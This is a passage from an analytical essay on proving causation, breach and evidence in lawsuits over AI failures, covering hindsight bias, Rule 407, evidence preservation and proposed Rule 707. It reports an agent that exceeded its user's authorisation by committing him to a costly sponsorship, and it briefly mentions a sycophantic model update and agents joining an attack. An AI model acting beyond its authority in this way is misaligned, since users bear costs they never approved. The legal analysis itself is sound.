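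In one example, a hospital uses a system that finds brain tumours more accurately than doctors do. The system misses an operable tumour and the patient dies. The hospital may agree with the family that a doctor would probably have found the tumour. The family takes a doctor's diagnosis as the default and concludes that the patient was harmed. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy.

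In another example, an automated car finds a stationary car in its path. A crash is eight seconds away, but the driver, Bob, is entitled to ten seconds' warning before taking over. The car steers into a safety fence and injures him. If doing nothing is the default, the car spared Bob a much worse injury. Bob says he could have swerved around the obstacle unhurt if the car had alerted him. If that is true and alerting him is the default, the car harmed him.

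Without the health chatbot, the user might have phoned a nurse or simply gone to bed. The bad advice left the user worse off than phoning would have, but perhaps no worse off than going to bed. In negligence, the baseline is what would have happened if the developer had taken reasonable care, so a court must identify the breach before it can estimate causation. Strict liability provides no standard of careful conduct to use as a baseline. A court might instead compare the outcome with what would have happened without the chatbot, and would then need evidence of what this user would have done.

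The definition also helps when either of two instructions was enough to produce the bad reply. The but-for test seems to count neither as a cause in that case. Beckers and colleagues use a broader definition of causation, under which the two instructions together are a cause and each is part of that cause.

### Hindsight

Causal figures can also make a danger seem more obvious than it was. If the instruction never prevents an unsafe answer, it caused 83 per cent of the unsafe answers given with it, but it would make unsafe only about 5 per cent of the conversations that would have been safe without it. Tian and Pearl call the second figure the probability of sufficiency. Both figures come from the same experiment, but a court looking back at an injury hears the 83 per cent figure, even though the developer faced something like the 5 per cent risk before the release.

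Knowing the outcome distorts people's judgement even without such figures. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of unfamiliar historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told how an event ended thought that ending had been more likely than people who hadn't been told, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

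Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski found a similar effect on judgements of negligence in 1995. They asked people whether a city should take precautions against a flood. Three-quarters of those who considered the question before any flood thought a flood was too unlikely to justify more precautions. A majority of those who considered it after a flood found the decision not to take more precautions negligent. A procedure meant to correct the bias made no significant difference.

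Radiologists have to tell unavoidable misses from careless ones when a patient turns out to have cancer and someone looks again at an earlier scan. In a lung cancer screening project at the Mayo Clinic, reported in 1983, about 90 per cent of the tumours in the outer parts of the lungs were visible on earlier X-rays once doctors knew where to look, but a careful doctor might still have missed them at the time. A fairer test is to mix the disputed scan with others and give them to radiologists who don't know which one led to a complaint. If most of them miss the tumour too, the original miss is weak evidence of carelessness.

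Testers of learned systems could copy this. Besides having an outsider write the test messages, they could hide from graders which version of the chatbot produced each reply. To assess breach, a court could give independent engineers the developer's pre-release records, mixed with records from similar products that hurt nobody, and ask what further tests they would have required. The developer's failure to test emergency messages looks careless if 18 out of 20 engineers ask for that test, but careless mainly in hindsight if only two do.

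The mixture has to be realistic. A radiologist who expects cancer in half the scans will look harder than one who expects it in 1 in 200, and engineers who know they are taking part in a lawsuit will look harder for dangers. Blinding is also impossible once a case is famous.

### A later fix as evidence

Developers often change a system after it hurts someone, and jurors may take the change as an admission. In American federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars claimants from using a later measure that would have made the injury less likely to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. An English judge gave one reason in 1869, when he rejected the idea that because "the world gets wiser as it gets older" it must have been foolish before. Another reason is that a company might delay a repair if it expected claimants to use it as evidence.

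The court may still admit evidence of the fix for other purposes, including to show that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that. Suppose the chatbot's developer adds the exception for urgent symptoms two weeks after the injury. The user can't offer the exception as proof of carelessness. But if the developer testifies that no instruction could have made the chatbot recognise emergencies, the user can introduce the exception to show that one did. A developer who concedes that the exception was possible can usually keep it out of evidence.

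The rule covers only measures taken after the injury in dispute, so the order of events is important for software that changes every few weeks. A fix made after one user's injury may come before another's. If the developer corrected the instruction on the chatbot's website but not in its phone app, someone later injured through the app could use the correction as evidence of what the developer knew.

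Many federal courts also distinguish a fix from the investigation that led to it. In those courts, someone already harmed by OpenAI's sycophantic update couldn't use the update's withdrawal to prove negligence, but might be able to use the company's analysis of what went wrong. State rules vary, and California's rule against using later fixes as evidence does not apply to strict product liability, so jurors in such a case may hear about the fix itself.

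### Whether the evidence still exists

These tests are possible only if the system still exists. Companies replace models every few months, while a lawsuit may start years after an injury. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. But another firm that built a chatbot on one of those models might still have lost the instructions it gave the model.

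American federal courts can penalise a party that fails to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence for a lawsuit. The duty to keep it usually begins when the party should expect to be sued. The most severe penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that the lost material was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of it. A developer that deletes an old model on schedule, before anyone complains, will probably avoid these most severe penalties.

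Under the EU's new product liability directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. But the duty covers evidence the manufacturer has at its disposal, so if the model no longer exists, the directive's presumption against manufacturers that withhold evidence may not help the claimant. The weights would also be of little use to a claimant without the computers to run them. An independent expert could instead test the model on the developer's machines.

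*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) treats the interaction log as the main evidence in cases involving agents. A court would look for where the agent departed from the task its user had authorised. In one of Yao's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he could not pay, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He had authorised the agent to contact people but not to agree to a sponsorship, and with a complete log a court could find the message in which it did so.

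Yao would make such logging part of a developer's duty of care. That would be an improvement, because without logs the parties often dispute what the agent did. But a log records only what happened, so a tester who wants to know whether a confirmation step would have prevented the sponsorship deal has to restart the agent from the logged step with the confirmation added.

Establishing what caused a failure becomes very difficult when many agents interact. Tian and Pearl warn that their probabilities of causation are too crude for causes that work through several stages, because the steps between cause and effect also matter. Replaying the whole event is also unlikely to work. About 700 agents joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and failed runs in Canale and Soulis's simulated shop averaged 66 steps. If each agent in the attack took that many, a full replay would have to match 46,200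 steps. Even with a 99.99 per cent chance of a match at each step, it would succeed only about 1 per cent of the time. Investigators would have to restart a few agents from selected points and rely on the logs for the rest.

### Getting the evidence into court

An expert who reruns a model and testifies about the results must satisfy Federal Rule of Evidence 702, which requires the judge to check that the expert used reliable methods. The standard is less clear when a lawyer offers AI output without an expert, such as a printout showing that another model classified the chatbot's reply as dangerous. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, proposed Rule 707 to hold such output to the same standard as expert testimony.

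The proposal attracted more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' agenda for its 7 May 2026 meeting. At that meeting, the committee decided not to advance the rule for now. Its revised draft replaces the broad term "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and normally requires an expert to explain how the system produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

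Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators have tested it. These are also good questions about any model that a party uses as an evaluator. When Claude Opus 5.5 assessed the same medical device documents five times, it gave three different verdicts, and a printout of a single reply would not have shown this. If nobody can explain how a system reaches its results, the judge should usually exclude them under the note, although validation studies showing a low error rate may justify admitting them.

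Courts will have to work without proposed Rule 707 for years, as Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible start more than three years away. The committee then planned a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project. Some critics had feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

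The delay matters less for the tests in the table than for AI opinions. Parties will normally present reruns and ablations through an expert, so Rule 702 already covers them. The user offers the chatbot's harmful reply as the event that caused the injury, not as an expert opinion, so Rule 707 would not cover it either.

### Findings that would change people's minds

Some of the disagreement about avoidable failures is factual, so evidence could reduce it. If nearly every clear malfunction came from a skipped precaution, people who judge the model's own ability would reach the same verdicts as people who judge only the developer's conduct. Researchers could test this by investigating a large sample of malfunctions and counting how many happened despite reasonable care. If many did, calling the model negligent would often mean blaming a careful developer, which would strengthen Ramakrishnan's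 case for judging the developer directly.

Whether to judge a developer by a single failure or by its system's average failure rate depends on where the failures occur. If a driving system's collisions cluster in situations that engineers can identify, such as queues outside schools, a good overall record is a poor excuse for a collision in one of them. If the collisions are scattered as unpredictably as the errors in Jordan's image classifiers, the developer has no particular situation to fix, and the failure rate is the fairer measure of its work.

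Whether a system is best compared with other models or with humans depends on who shares its error. If every model on the market misses an emergency that 19 out of 20 unaided nurses recognise, comparison with other models would treat an industry-wide flaw as normal. But if the nurses miss the emergency too, while a model on sale at the time for the same price reliably catches it, the human standard would excuse a developer who ignored a better product.

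The remaining disagreement is whether to judge developers by what people knew at the time of release or by what they know now. A forecast on the old model, using only messages and methods from before the release, could make that disagreement irrelevant to a particular case. If it predicts the failure, the developer should have known, and the failure meets even the stricter test of foreseeability. If no test available at the time would have revealed the danger, supporters of negligence will say the developer did nothing wrong, and supporters of strict liability can agree but still want the developer to pay.
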